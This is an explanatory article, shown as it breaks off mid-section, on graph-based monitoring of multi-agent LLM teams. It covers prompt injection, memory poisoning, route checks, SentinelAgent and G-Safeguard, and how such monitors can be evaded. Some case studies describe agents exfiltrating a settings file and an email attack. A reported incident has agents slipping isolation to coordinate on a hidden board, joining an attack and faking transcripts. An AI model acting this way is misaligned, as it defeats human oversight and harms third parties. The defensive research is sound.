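# Graph-based anomaly detection as a safeguard for multi-agent AI systems

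## Teams of AI agents as graphs, and how one bad agent affects the rest

Graph-based anomaly detection is a way to monitor a multi-agent system, a team of AI agents that exchange messages to do a task together. Each agent is usually a large language model. Software records the messages as a graph, in which agents are points and messages are arrows from sender to recipient, and searches it for points or arrows that do not fit. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as having four parts: a language model, a role, a memory of earlier exchanges and outside knowledge, and tools such as a web search engine.

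### Eight agents and one question

For example, a team of eight agents might have to decide whether gold is a good conductor of electricity. In the first round, each agent answers alone and gives a reason. In each later round, every agent reads the latest answers from the agents that can send it messages, then answers again. After three rounds, the team adopts the majority answer.

To draw this as a directed graph, make each agent a node and add an arrow, or edge, from agent 1 to agent 2 if agent 1's answers go to agent 2. The same information fits into an adjacency matrix, a grid of zeros and ones. Here is a four-agent version in which agent 1 writes to agents 2 and 3, and both of those write to agent 4:

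| From ↓ / to → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Row 1 of the matrix shows the agents that agent 1 writes to, and column 4 shows the agents that agent 4 reads. In the square of the matrix, the entry in row 1, column 4 is 2, because a claim from agent 1 can reach agent 4 in two steps by two different routes.

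Papers differ on whether the matrix's rows represent senders or receivers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, put senders in the rows, as above. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, put receivers there, and so does *INFA-Guard* (2026), another proposed safeguard. Code written for one convention will swap senders and receivers if it is given a matrix that uses the other.

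The pattern of arrows is called the topology. In a chain of eight, agent 1 writes to agent 2, agent 2 writes to agent 3, and so on, so a claim takes seven steps to get from agent 1 to agent 8. A cycle joins the two ends of a chain. A tree branches out from a root: agent 1 writes to agents 2 and 3, and each of those writes to others below it. A star has a hub that exchanges messages with the other seven agents, which do not write to each other. In a random graph, the arrows are chosen at random from the 56 possible ones (8 × 7). A density of 0.2 gives about eleven arrows, and a density of 1 gives all 56, which makes a complete graph.

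Papers do not always use these names for the same graph. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors cascade through agent teams, messages in the chain travel one way. The network statistics that Yu and colleagues report for their chain are consistent with links that run in both directions.

### Ways in, and three kinds of bad agent

Prompt injection puts hostile text into the instructions an agent follows, either directly or through something the agent reads, such as a web page. Memory poisoning plants false records in the agent's conversation history or in a database it consults. A tool attack misuses the agent's tools, for instance to steal a user's data. An attacker can also change a message in transit without compromising any agent, so that agent 1 writes "true" but agent 2 receives "false". Both Wang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues test their monitors against attacks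 on prompts, memory and tools, but not against message tampering, although *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that message tampering works on established multi-agent workflows.

Memory is a particular concern when several agents share it. An attacker who poisons shared memory can use it later to steal data or gain control. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) argues that poisoned shared memory makes a team much harder to return to a clean state than a single agent.

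Suppose an attacker rewrites agent 3's prompt so that the agent argues that gold is a poor conductor. Agent 3 is now compromised. Agent 5 reads the argument, switches its own answer and passes the argument on. It is infected rather than compromised, because the attacker never touched it. If agent 7 invents a wrong fact about gold in a different run with no attacker, it is faulty. The distinction matters for repair because restoring agent 3's prompt does not fix agent 5, whose prompt was never changed but whose memory now holds the false claim. Wang and colleagues put compromised and infected agents into a single "attacked" set, which never shrinks from one round to the next.

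Some cases fall between these categories. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes debates among three or five agents, with no attacker present, in which the experimenters place a false passage in the persona description of an exposed agent. That agent is honest and has a bad source, but its messages could look much like those of an infected agent.

Agents can spread malicious instructions as well as false beliefs. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called Prompt Infection, in which a compromised agent copies the malicious prompt into its messages and each recipient may copy it again. *From Spark to Fire* uses a randomly generated codeword unrelated to the task as a tracer, to measure adoption separately from the content of an argument. It records the share of agents that count as infected at each round. The experiment used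 five agents, five rounds and twenty trials per topology.

### How topology changes the spread

Yu and colleagues tested how topology affects teams of six agents, one of them an attacker, mainly using GPT-4o-mini. They prompted the attacker with a wrong answer and told it to defend that answer as its own view and rebut any agent that disagreed. They prompted the honest agents to weigh the others' reasoning and update their answers if they found it valid. Each agent answered once on its own, and then the agents exchanged messages for nine more turns. The three question sets contained 153 statements that a GPT model had written to be factually true, 127 commonsense questions and 113 multi-step maths problems.

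The table shows the honest agents' average percentage accuracy on the factual statements at the tenth turn. The last column shows the one-attacker test repeated with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model. Those teams began at 76 to 79 per cent, while the GPT-4o-mini teams all began at 93 to 95 per cent.

| Topology | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers | One attacker, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
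| Chain | 93.7 | 84.2 | 81.4 | 28.6 |
| Cycle | 91.8 | 78.2 | 71.7 | 15.1 |
| Binary tree | 92.6 | 75.0 | 63.4 | 20.0 |
| Star | 92.9 | 66.8 | 57.0 | 9.4 |
| Complete graph | 93.5 | 80.4 | 58.5 | 18.9 |

Without an attacker, the topologies barely differed. One attacker lowered the chain's score by about ten points and the star's by twenty-six. On the commonsense questions, the chain lost nothing, while the star fell from 64.1 to 53.5 per cent. The attacker had much less effect on maths, where all five topologies finished between 83 and 86 per cent, compared with 88 to 89 without an attacker, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation step by step but not a bare fact.

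The results from Yu and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that less connected teams are safer from contagion. With one attacker, the complete graph, which has every possible link, did better than the cycle, the tree and the star on factual statements, and it did best of all five graphs on maths.

The experiment changed the attacker's position along with the topology, since the attacker sat at the end of the chain, at the root of the tree and at the centre of the star. Yu and colleagues compared final accuracy with the attacker's eigenvector centrality, which is high for an agent whose neighbours are themselves well connected. The rank correlation was −0.90 on both the factual and the commonsense questions, meaning that teams tended to do worse when the attacker was more central. That is a strong correlation, although it comes from only five topologies and vanished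 on maths. Yu and colleagues nevertheless took the results as a sign that standard graph measures predict safety poorly. Position doesn't fully explain the results, because when they moved the star's attacker from the centre to the edge, final accuracy on the commonsense questions rose by only two points, from 53.5 to 55.5.

The "star" graph that Yu and colleagues used was probably a hub plus a ring joining the outer agents. They give its network efficiency (the average, over all pairs of agents, of one divided by the shortest distance between them) as 0.833. With six agents, a hub plus a ring has exactly that efficiency, while a plain star has 0.667. If so, each honest agent read three others, including the attacker, compared with five, including the attacker, in the complete graph. The share of hostile messages among those an agent reads may then matter more than the number of links. The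 two-attacker column is consistent with this. Hostile messages rise to two in five in the complete graph, and its accuracy drops to nearly that of the star.

An attacker's influence also depends on the kind of content it spreads. When the attacker pushed stereotypes instead of false facts, GPT-4o-mini teams kept rejecting them almost every time. In a further test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, five attackers produced harmful text, but the one remaining honest agent did not follow them. Its toxicity score was 0.10, while the attackers averaged 0.92. Yu and colleagues credit the safety training of the individual models, but their appendix reports that the scores of teams built on Llama 3.1 70B fell from about 96 per cent on the stereotype questions to between 69 and 73 per cent.

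The underlying model can matter as much as the topology, and newer tests support this. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared topologies across several models on harmful and benign tasks. For Qwen3-VL, the star was the riskiest topology, scoring 37 per cent on the paper's harm measure (HT) against 20 to 21 for the chain and the mesh. For Llama 70B, the mesh was riskiest. GPT-5.4 scored no more than 3 per cent in any topology. The size of the effect and the ranking of topologies in the NetSafe figures will therefore probably both be different for a team of current models.

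### What a filter on single messages can miss

Many existing safeguards check one text at a time. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that classifies an agent's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. It can catch a request for bomb-making instructions, but misinformation contains far fewer signs that it can detect.

Yu and colleagues give an example from a complete graph with two attackers, in which the agents judged the statement that, by the first law of thermodynamics, energy cannot be created or destroyed. One attacker argued that the statement was false because it left out the fact that energy can change form. The argument is polite, relevant and partly correct, and it contains nothing that a filter for toxic language would flag. An honest agent began with the correct answer, "True", switched at the fourth turn, and by the tenth was defending "False" with the attacker's argument.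 Its last message called "False" the "reference answer", a phrase that had passed into the discussion from the attackers' instructions.

A monitor with the whole graph could use facts that no single message contains. It could detect that the agent changed its answer after reading certain neighbours' messages, that the argument appeared first in one place and then spread along the arrows, and that an odd phrase spread with it. In the gold example, agent 5's message looks like an ordinary opinion until it is compared with the message agent 3 sent one round earlier. The monitor could also detect tampering in transit by comparing the text one agent sent with the text the next received, if the record holds both.

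A method that looks for the odd one out does not establish which answers are true, so it relies on most agents being sound. As bad answers spread through the team, fewer agents are. Wang and colleagues tested prompt injection on commonsense questions and found that, in undefended DeepSeek-V3 teams arranged in random graphs, the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers rose from 24 per cent to 76 per cent after three rounds. When most agents are wrong, the one that stands out may well be one that still has the right answer, which is one reason to check the graph after every round, as their detector does, rather than once at the end.

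### How to score a monitor

Most detectors give each agent an anomaly score, which measures how far the agent departs from what the detector expects, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In a hypothetical 100 runs of the eight-agent team, each with one compromised agent, there are 100 bad agents and 700 honest ones. The monitor flags 120 agents, and 80 of those are bad.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
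|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged agents that are bad | 80 of 120 = 67% |
| Recall | Share of bad agents that the monitor flags | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of honest agents that the monitor flags | 40 of 700 = 5.7% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random bad agent scores above a random honest one | In one run the bad agent outscores 6 of 7 honest agents: 0.86 |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of agents that give malicious or wrong output | 3 of 8 agents answer wrongly: 37.5% |

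AUROC does not depend on any threshold. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Precision depends on how common attacks are, and would be far lower here if only one run in a hundred held a compromised agent. ASR measures the state of the team, so a defence can lower it without identifying every attacker. It also includes mistakes by uncompromised agents, so a team with no attacker can have an ASR well above zero. Some tests instead use ASR to mean the share of attacks that reach their goal, so 12 successes in 50 attempts would be an ASR of 24 per cent.

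### Origins in general graph anomaly detection

Researchers were searching graphs for nodes that do not fit before teams of language models existed. Earlier applications included online social networks, where each node is a user with attributes such as demographic details and posts. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) traces methods of this kind to AMEN in 2016, Radar in 2017 and Anomalous in 2018. None of these used deep learning, and they worked poorly when each node had many attributes. This limitation matters for graphs of agents because a text embedding represents an agent's message as a long list of numbers, each of which is an attribute.

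DOMINANT, which Ding and colleagues published in 2019, brought in a graph neural network, a model that updates each node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2021) sets out, it has three parts. An encoder compresses every node into a short code, one decoder tries to rebuild the links from the codes, and another tries to rebuild the attributes. Normal nodes tend to agree with their neighbours, so the model rebuilds them more easily, and a large error suggests an anomaly. *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2023) writes the score of a node as

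anomaly score = attribute error + α × link error

where α sets how much the links count. PREM and TAM, both from 2023, drop the rebuilding and score a node by how well it matches the nodes around it.

The earlier graph anomaly detection methods DOMINANT, PREM and TAM transfer badly to agent teams. Pan and colleagues tested them on agent graphs in chain, tree, star and random topologies. Against prompt injection on commonsense questions, AUROC lay between 0.44 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. Tool attacks were easier to detect. DOMINANT and PREM scored 0.86 or more in every topology, though TAM stayed between 0.52 and 0.71. DOMINANT did worst against memory attacks on commonsense questions, where its AUROC of 0.27 to 0.33 means it usually ranked the attackers as more normal than the honest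 agents. Pan and colleagues attribute the poor results to the fixed notion of normality that such methods learn, because what counts as a normal message in an agent team changes with every question.

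## Recording who talks to whom and checking the routes against what is allowed

The older graph detectors failed on agent teams partly because normal messages change with every question. The rules about which agents may write to each other change far less often. In the four-agent team described earlier, for example, the developer knows before the first run that agent 2 should never write to agent 3. A monitor can check for that message without using the question at all, as long as the system records who sends each message and who receives it.

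### What to log

| What the log holds | What it becomes in the graph | What a monitor misses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | The two ends of an edge, and its direction | Messages between agents that should have no contact |
| Time | The order of the edges | Whether agent 5 changed its answer before or after it read agent 3's |
| Content | Text attached to the edge | Harmful messages on permitted routes |
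| Tool call, with arguments and result | An edge from an agent to a tool | Misuse of tools, such as an email to a stranger |
| Writes to shared memory, and later reads | Edges from an agent to a file or database, and from there to its readers | False claims that spread without any message |

Developers can easily overlook communication through shared memory, because an agent that saves a file does not address it to anyone. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), an Australian government summary of a study by the Gradient Institute, gives an example from a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed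 and had recently become corrupted. They all began trying to recover it, although humans repeatedly told them it had never existed. A graph of messages would include the original request, but it would show how the error reached the other agents only if it also had a node for the file and an edge from the file to each agent that found it.

Agent platforms already record much of this information for debugging and compliance. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of record they commonly keep: the agents' plans and reasoning, their tool calls, their messages to each other, and system events such as errors, retries and timeouts. When one agent delegates a task, it collects the records of the work it can see. If the recipient delegates part of the task again, the recipient keeps its own records and returns them when it finishes, so the planner at the top ends up with the full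 log.

A compromised agent in the middle of that chain could presumably return an incomplete record. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an attacker can inject prompts and misuse tools but cannot forge an agent's identity or alter the log. For agents run by other organisations, they assume remote attestation, in which a distant machine supplies cryptographic evidence of what it is running.

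They also draw the graph differently from most of the work covered so far. Each node is a step, such as a tool call or a message, and the edges record which step came earlier, which step delegated another, and where data flowed. The gold team of eight agents would be eight nodes in a graph of agents, but at least 24 in a graph of steps, because each agent answers three times. A graph of steps preserves the order of events. If agent 2 writes to agent 4 at 11 a.m. and agent 1 writes to agent 2 at noon, a graph of agents without times shows a route from 1 to 4 that no claim could have taken.

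### Turning traces into a graph

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does as it runs. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, and the spans from one request make up a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines separate span types for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool.

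Suppose agent 1 asks agent 2 to check a fact, and agent 2 searches the web. Under the rules that Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, gives its customers, the caller records the handoff, so agent 1 emits an "invoke_agent" span. Agent 2 then emits a "chat" span for the call to its language model and an "execute_tool" span for the search, both under its own name. A short program can convert these records:

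- The "invoke_agent" span becomes an edge from agent 1 to agent 2.
- The "execute_tool" span becomes an edge from agent 2 to the search tool.
- The "chat" span adds text to the node for agent 2.

Every span also carries a conversation identifier, which tells the program which spans belong to the same run.

Errors in the labels cause errors in the graph. Honeycomb warns that a span without an agent name appears as "Unknown". If three agents lack names, a simple converter will merge them into one node that seems to talk to every other agent. If a sub-agent reuses its parent's name, a handoff between them looks like an agent messaging itself.

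One central program may run a debate, collecting every agent's answer and pasting the relevant ones into the next round of prompts. The spans would then show the program calling each agent and no agent calling another. Converting these spans directly into a graph would produce a star centered on the program, even if every agent had read every other agent's answer. Recovering the real graph requires the program to log which agents' answers it put into each agent's prompt.

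Writes to shared memory can also go unrecorded at this stage. Honeycomb's documentation lists nine operations, including retrieval, but none for writing to shared memory. Unless the agent saves its notes through a tool call, the developer has to add a record of the write.

The format is still changing. OpenTelemetry lists its agent conventions as "Development" and has announced their transfer to a separate repository in a notice titled *Moved*. Under these conventions, existing software built on version 1.36.0 or earlier should not change the version it emits by default. Two agents in the same team could therefore record the same kind of event under different field names, and a converter that recognises only one set would lose edges without warning.

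### Permitted links and observed links

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two graphs. The static graph contains every link the design allows, including those between each agent and the tools it may use. The dynamic graph contains the messages and tool calls that occurred in one run. The basic route check looks for anything in the dynamic graph that is missing from the static one.

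With adjacency matrices, this takes one comparison per cell. Call the permitted matrix P and the observed matrix O. An edge from agent i to agent j is a violation if

O(i, j) = 1 and P(i, j) = 0

In the four-agent team, row 2, column 3 of P is 0. If the log contains a message from agent 2 to agent 3, the same cell of O is 1, and the monitor raises an alarm.

The check is much stronger in some topologies than in others. A one-way chain of eight agents permits 7 of the 56 possible one-way links, so a message along any of the other 49 is a violation. A star of eight agents permits 14 links, all to or from the hub. A complete graph permits all 56, so the check can never find a forbidden message between its members. A compromised hub doesn't need a forbidden link either, since it may already write to every other agent. He et al. see the same danger in a central orchestrator, an agent that assigns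 work to the others, and suggest that designers restrict whom it may contact in certain situations.

Permitted links can also combine into a route that nobody intended. If agent 1 may read customer records and write to agent 2, and agent 2 may send email, then customer data can leave the company even though every link is permitted. A monitor therefore has to check sequences of links as well as individual ones. This is easy when a team passes work along in a fixed order, because every run should follow the same route. With an orchestrator, the route depends on the request and the orchestrator's decisions, so a new route may be legitimate. If the agents share a ledger that they can all read and add to, a false entry from an early round can cause problems several rounds later, and the monitor has to connect those problems to the entry.

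A developer can use the static graph before the team runs. Systems often fail to enforce permissions on tools, according to He and colleagues. For example, the configuration may assign the calendar tool to one agent while the software lets any agent call it. A static graph drawn from the configuration alone would then show the calendar as better protected than it is. The Digital Transformation Agency's criteria for Australian government agencies suggest defining which components route messages between agents and how the agency governs those routing decisions. A developer needs much the same information to draw the static graph correctly.

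### How SentinelAgent works

SentinelAgent is a language-model agent that runs alongside the team, reads its traces and can raise an alarm or intervene. It carries out three kinds of check:

- **Nodes:** Did the agent or tool behave according to its role? An agent fails if it calls a tool outside its permissions or makes up part of a plan.
- **Edges:** Does the message or call contain injected instructions, or change a task without authority?
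- **Paths:** Does a sequence of steps match a known pattern of attack, even if each step looks harmless?

The Event Monitor uses OpenTelemetry and Phoenix, an open-source tracing platform, to collect events in near real time, and it queues them so that the agents do not have to wait. It then converts the events into nodes and edges and adds context, such as each agent's current permissions and past violations.

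The Behaviour Analyser checks the graph, using fixed rules for permissions and language models for the text. Granite Guardian 3.2, an IBM model, looks for attempts to override an agent's safety rules and for tool calls the agent has invented. LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail, looks for prompt injection in the exchanges between nodes. The analyser then compares the route with a library of attack paths. If it finds a match, it looks for alarms already raised along that route and repeats the text checks with a lower threshold.

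The route therefore affects how much evidence the text check needs to raise an alarm. Suppose the alarm threshold is normally a risk score of 0.8, but drops to 0.5 on a suspicious route. A message that scores 0.6 would pass on an ordinary route but raise an alarm on a suspicious one. If the second check also finds nothing, SentinelAgent sends the case to a human.

The Risk Responder writes the alert. For a fault in one agent, it names the agent and the rule it broke. For a failure that involves several agents, it traces the route back to where the attack entered and suggests repairs.

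To start the attack-path library, a language model reads the team's roles, tasks and tools, then drafts a list of expected and dangerous behaviour for each agent. It proposes attack paths based on what each agent can do and which tools it can reach. He and colleagues considered treating every route outside the expected list as a possible attack, but rejected this because it would cause too many false alarms. Security experts correct the draft, add attacks specific to their organisation, and later review the alarms and logs to find attacks that the monitor missed.

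A monitor that flags every unexpected route will catch new attacks that take such routes, but it will also flag unusual legitimate work. A monitor that flags only routes in the library will raise fewer false alarms, but it will miss attacks that combine permitted links in new ways, unless the text checks catch them.

### An attack on a permitted route

The first case study by He and colleagues is an email assistant with three agents. The Classifier rates each incoming email, the Summarizer prepares important ones for the user, and the Responder answers routine ones. The tools include a listener that receives mail, a sender, and an information checker with access to the user's calendar.

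| Route | Normal use | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Listener → Classifier → Summarizer → user | Notify the user of important mail | None listed |
| Listener → Classifier → Responder → sender | Answer a routine email | Send out false content from the user's account |
| Listener → Classifier → Responder → information checker → Responder → sender | Check the calendar, then answer | Reveal the user's private schedule |

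A route check alone would catch some attacks. For example, if the Summarizer called the email sender directly, the monitor could block the call without reading any content. But both attacks in the case study follow the same sequence of agents and tools as ordinary work, so the monitor can only distinguish them by their content.

In one trace, an outsider sent an email disguised as a notice from the personnel department, asking the assistant to forward it to another address. The Responder did so, including a link to a malicious website. SentinelAgent detected the attack from the instructions in the email, the copied content in the outgoing message and the unauthorised recipient. The recipient may be the simplest of these to check, because a monitor could compare two edges and require the address at the end of the route to match the one at the start, without having to judge language.

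The same rule would miss the calendar attack. The outsider asked what the user was doing at that moment, and the Responder checked the calendar and told the outsider about a family dinner and its time. Checking the calendar was part of the Responder's job and the reply went to the correct recipient, but it contained more than it should have. Changing the tool would probably work better than adding a monitor. If the calendar returned only "free" or "busy", the Responder would have had no details to reveal.

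He et al. also list "path deviation" among the signs of both attacks, because the Classifier sent the email to the Responder rather than the Summarizer. But that step is part of two normal routes, so it is wrong only if the email should have been rated differently. The monitor cannot determine that without reading the email.

The overlap also creates a problem for the library of attack paths. If the library stored only the order of the nodes, every routine reply would match an attack and go through the stricter check. A human would then have to review every reply that passed, even though the assistant is meant to reply automatically. He et al. say that a match also depends on what the nodes and edges did, which avoids this problem but again makes the result depend on the text checks.

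### An attack that joins two ordinary routes

The second case study uses Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft. An Orchestrator assigns file reading to FileSurfer, web browsing to WebSurfer, and running programs to CodeExecutor. All of them share a ledger.

In one trace, the user asked the team to open and process a file that contained instructions to run a program. The Orchestrator passed the instructions on, and CodeExecutor ran code that uploaded a private settings file to an outside server. In other traces, the instructions were on a web page or the team wrote the code itself. In one of these, the program failed at first, and the agents repaired the attacker's code and ran it again.

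Unlike the email attacks, the attacks on Magentic-One were visible in the route. He and colleagues list two attack paths, each of which joins two normal routes and adds one step. Judging by the node numbers, in one path the agents read a file and then run code that reaches the web, and in the other they read a web page and then run code that reaches the file system. None of the normal routes listed ends with code reaching either place.

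The extra step does not by itself show an attack, because He and colleagues describe reading a file and then running code to analyse it as a typical request. A legitimate program may also save a chart to a file or download data. A rule against code that accesses the web would stop the upload, but also useful work. SentinelAgent therefore combined the route with evidence from the text, such as the suspicious instructions, the Orchestrator's failure to question them and CodeExecutor's breach of policy.

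The planted file also imitated the team's own transcript, including a warning from the agent that runs code and a "yes" that the user never gave. A monitor that built its graph from the printed transcript might have added an approval that never happened. Structured spans should prevent this, because the forged lines stay inside the content of a single message and do not create new edges.

The evidence for monitoring the structure of a team at runtime is much weaker than the "strong empirical support" He and colleagues claim. They made the traces themselves, for two systems and a handful of attacks, and report neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate, so their cases show how the checks could work but not how often they would. SentinelAgent also depends on language models that read the attacker's text, and He and colleagues acknowledge that hostile input could mislead those models.

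### Which files and services agents reach

A log can also record what each agent opens. Two agents that never exchange a message may still use the same folders. An agent that suddenly behaves differently from others doing the same work may be compromised. *Consensus–Bayesian Anomaly Detection in Agentic Access Graphs*, an abstract on the 2026 website of the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a detector for this kind of change. *A Consensus-Bayesian Framework for Detecting Malicious Activity in Enterprise Directory Access Graphs* (Uppuluri, Noushad and Kumar, 2026) describes what appears to be the same method for human users.

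For each directory, the method builds a matrix of how strongly the users influence one another, calculated from their access to its files. Each row adds up to 1. Uppuluri and colleagues give an example with three users:

| Influence on ↓ / from → | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1, before | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| User 1, after | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| User 2, before | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| User 2, after | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
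| User 3, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| User 3, after | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

The links are the same before and after, so a route check would find nothing. The method measures the change in the weights by squaring the difference in each cell, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The squares add up to 0.28, so the change is about 0.53. The method flags the directory if this exceeds a threshold.

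The main detector uses a model of how opinions spread. Each agent has an "opinion" about each directory, and the model updates it using the opinions of the agents that influence it. In a strongly connected component, a group in which every member can influence every other directly or through others, the opinions should settle on a common value as long as the members follow the same logic. A compromised agent breaks this pattern, and the variance of the opinions rises. If the rise is Δv, the detector calculates

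L = 1 − exp(−α × Δv)

where α sets the sensitivity. It then updates π, the probability that something is wrong:

new π = L × π / (L × π + (1 − L) × (1 − π))

If π starts at 0.1 and the rise gives an L of 0.8, the new π is 0.31. With an online prior, the next update starts from 0.31, and a second rise of the same size takes π to 0.64. With a static prior, the next update starts from 0.1 again, so the second rise also gives 0.31.

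In the formula Uppuluri and colleagues give, if the variance does not rise in some round, L is 0 and π drops to 0. An online prior of 0 then stays at 0, whatever happens later. An attacker could wait for one such round and then never set off the alarm, so a working version would need to keep π above some minimum.

*Consensus–Bayesian Anomaly Detection in Agentic Access Graphs* tests a detector on artificial data with seven agents and seven directories. The detector reacted when an agent stopped following the group's logic, but not when only the weights shifted within a group. Measuring variance separately for each group located the attack more clearly than measuring it across all agents. As the disturbance grew, the online prior reached its maximum sooner than the static one. The abstract gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, and seven agents are far fewer than a large company might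 run. The method would also probably miss an agent that steals files from a folder it normally uses, since the agent's access pattern need not change.

### Messages outside the record

All of these checks depend on the log. If agents communicate by a route that nobody records, the graph will look normal however many messages they exchange.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how large that gap can be. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to isolate them from one another. But about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees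 and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

METR did not test a graph monitor, so we can only infer how one would have performed. The design permitted no links between these agents, so the static graph would have had 1,200 nodes and no edges. A log limited to declared links would also have contained no messages between them, so the graph built from it would have matched the static graph. The route check would therefore have raised no alarm during one of the largest known cases of unauthorised communication between agents.

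A log of network or storage access might have worked better, because messages between separate agents have to be stored or carried somewhere. If the infrastructure had recorded each agent's reads and writes, a monitor could have looked for data that one agent wrote and another read soon afterwards. Each match would be an edge between those two agents in a graph that should have no edges.

The volume of traffic, which averaged more than 500 messages and files an hour, might also have stood out. Over 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. An alarm on the first night would have given OpenAI more than two days to respond before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

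It is harder to say whether anyone would have noticed the alarm. Agents often have good reasons to use the same storage, so a monitor that flagged every shared file would raise too many false alarms to be useful. It would need a baseline of ordinary sharing on that service, and no one has measured the false-positive rate for this situation.

The agents must also be unable to change the log. METR found that agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successfully faked passages. All the faking it found was small in scale, but those passages showed a different command from the one the agent ran. Zhang and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming a trustworthy log. A record kept by the storage service would be harder for an agent to fake than its own transcript, and a disagreement between the two would itself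 be a warning.

Even the investigators did not have a complete graph. The agents had also used other boards, one of them about five hours older than the main one, and METR's data was missing a small part of the communication. METR had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

Agents can coordinate without sending each other messages. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes two companies' pricing agents that raise prices together by watching each other, a form of collusion that only a record of their actions could reveal.

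### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued jointly with security agencies from four other countries in May 2026, recommends that developers keep "unified audit logs for all inter-agent interactions". The other agencies include CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, and authorities in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

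The recommendation is in a part of the guidance meant mainly for developers and vendors, though operators are encouraged to use the same points when choosing a product. That part also recommends logging each agent's use of tools, with the results in a form people can read, and recording who delegated what to whom. Developers should keep a register of trusted agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any that are not on it. In a graph monitor, that comparison checks the nodes, and it would catch an unknown agent before it sent a message. It would not have helped in the OpenAI case if, as seems likely, OpenAI had started every agent on the board itself.

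The guidance describes several of the gaps discussed above. A compromised agent may use hidden channels or alter logs, and tools may operate outside the monitor's coverage. The guidance also says that complete logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful signals hard to find.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a further notice on 24 July for organisations in general. The agency asks them to monitor agents' activities, decisions and interactions with other systems throughout a task, and suggests live monitoring, logs of actions and outcomes, and alerts for anomalous or unauthorised behaviour.

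Interactions between different companies' agents are also difficult to monitor, because each company normally logs only what happens in its own systems. For companies whose agents work together under common rules, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggests monitoring messages and actions across all the agents and requiring the companies to share the relevant data. A buyer might find nothing unusual in its own log of an offer from one supplier's agent, but a monitor with the suppliers' records as well could detect that several agents had changed their prices at the same moment.

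## Detectors trained on labelled attacks

A route check cannot detect an attacker who uses only permitted routes, so a monitor also has to judge what the agents write. One way to build such a monitor is to run many teams with planted attackers, label each agent as attacked or not, and train a model to predict the labels. Wang and colleagues built G-Safeguard this way, combining the message text with the graph of who sent messages to whom.

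### How G-Safeguard scores an agent

At the end of each round, G-Safeguard builds a graph of the conversation so far. It first turns the text into numbers with an embedding model such as MiniLM, a small language model that maps texts with similar meanings to similar lists of numbers. If T stands for the embedding model, the node for agent i starts with

h(i) = T(latest reply of agent i, all its earlier replies)

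Each edge also carries numbers, which represent the messages that agent j has sent to agent i. Some edges carry more messages than others, so a learned function F merges the embeddings into one list of fixed length:

e(j, i) = F(T(message 1), T(message 2), …, T(message K))

The result of F doesn't depend on the order of the messages. An agent that wrote "good conductor" and then "poor conductor" gets the same edge numbers as one that wrote them in the opposite order, although only the first change could be an infection. Edge numbers add the most information when an agent sends different messages to different recipients. In a debate where everyone receives the same reply, they largely repeat what is already in the node.

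A graph neural network then updates every node with the numbers of the agents that write to it:

new h(i) = COMB(h(i), AGGR of ψ(h(j), e(j, i)) over all agents j that write to i)

Here ψ combines a sender's numbers with those of the edge, AGGR merges the results from all senders, and COMB combines the merged result with the agent's own numbers. Each pass through this formula is a layer. After two layers, agent 4's numbers can depend on those of an agent two steps away.

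The last step turns each node's numbers into an attack probability:

p(i) = σ(f(h(i))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function f reduces the list to a single number, and σ converts that number into a probability. If G-Safeguard flags an agent, it cuts that agent's outgoing links for the next round.

### One update by hand

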